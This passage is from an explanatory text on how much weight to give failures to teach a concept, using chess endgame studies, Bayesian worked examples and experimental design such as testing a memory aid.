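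For the new ending, Michie and Hayes-Michie sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest solutions in the database and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three answered, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. The researchers suggest that the complexity of the problem awed the grandmasters. That may be true, but people also ignore requests because they are busy or not interested, so the ten missing replies don't show that those grandmasters failed to understand the ending.

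### When a failure deserves more weight

Failures with several teaching methods are stronger evidence that a concept is unlearnable than repeated failures with one method. Suppose researchers in the worked example give the same lesson to five new groups, and every group fails. This practically rules out the possibility that the concept is learnable and the lesson is good. But a bad lesson would keep failing even if the concept were learnable, so the probability that the concept is unlearnable rises only to 0.40.

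If the researchers instead try five methods, each with an independent 50% chance of being bad for this concept, and all five fail, the probability that the concept is unlearnable rises to 0.79. A learnable concept would produce five failures only if almost every method happened to be bad for it.

Real methods are seldom so independent. Five lessons may use different examples and explanations but all last 15 minutes, or all depend on the same researcher's mistaken idea of the concept. Several kinds of very brief training did little to help people recognise machine-written text, but none of them resembled years of daily use. Researchers could get close to independence by asking separate teams to design lessons without seeing each other's, and by giving each team plenty of teaching time to divide as it chooses.

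A failure also counts for more if researchers predicted it from a measured human limit. Suppose a concept has versions with two, three, five and six interacting variables, and nobody can break the larger versions into smaller steps. Based on earlier work on capacity limits, researchers predict that people will learn the versions with two and three variables but not those with five and six. Bad teaching could produce the same pattern, but it could also produce failures on all four versions or on an irregular mixture of them.

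If the predicted pattern has a probability of 0.8 when the limit is real and 0.1 when it isn't, seeing the pattern multiplies the odds that the limit is real by eight. A researcher who started with a probability of 0.20 would end up at 0.67. The researcher has to make the prediction before seeing the results, because a prediction made afterwards doesn't test whether the limit is real.

The researchers can further test their reason for the failure by removing the supposed obstacle. If they blame memory, they can give some people a notepad and others an aid that doesn't relieve memory, such as a larger picture. If only the notepad helps, that supports the claim that people can't learn the concept without one. The notepad group's success also shows that the examples contain the concept and that people can understand the explanation they were given, which is hard to establish when everyone fails.
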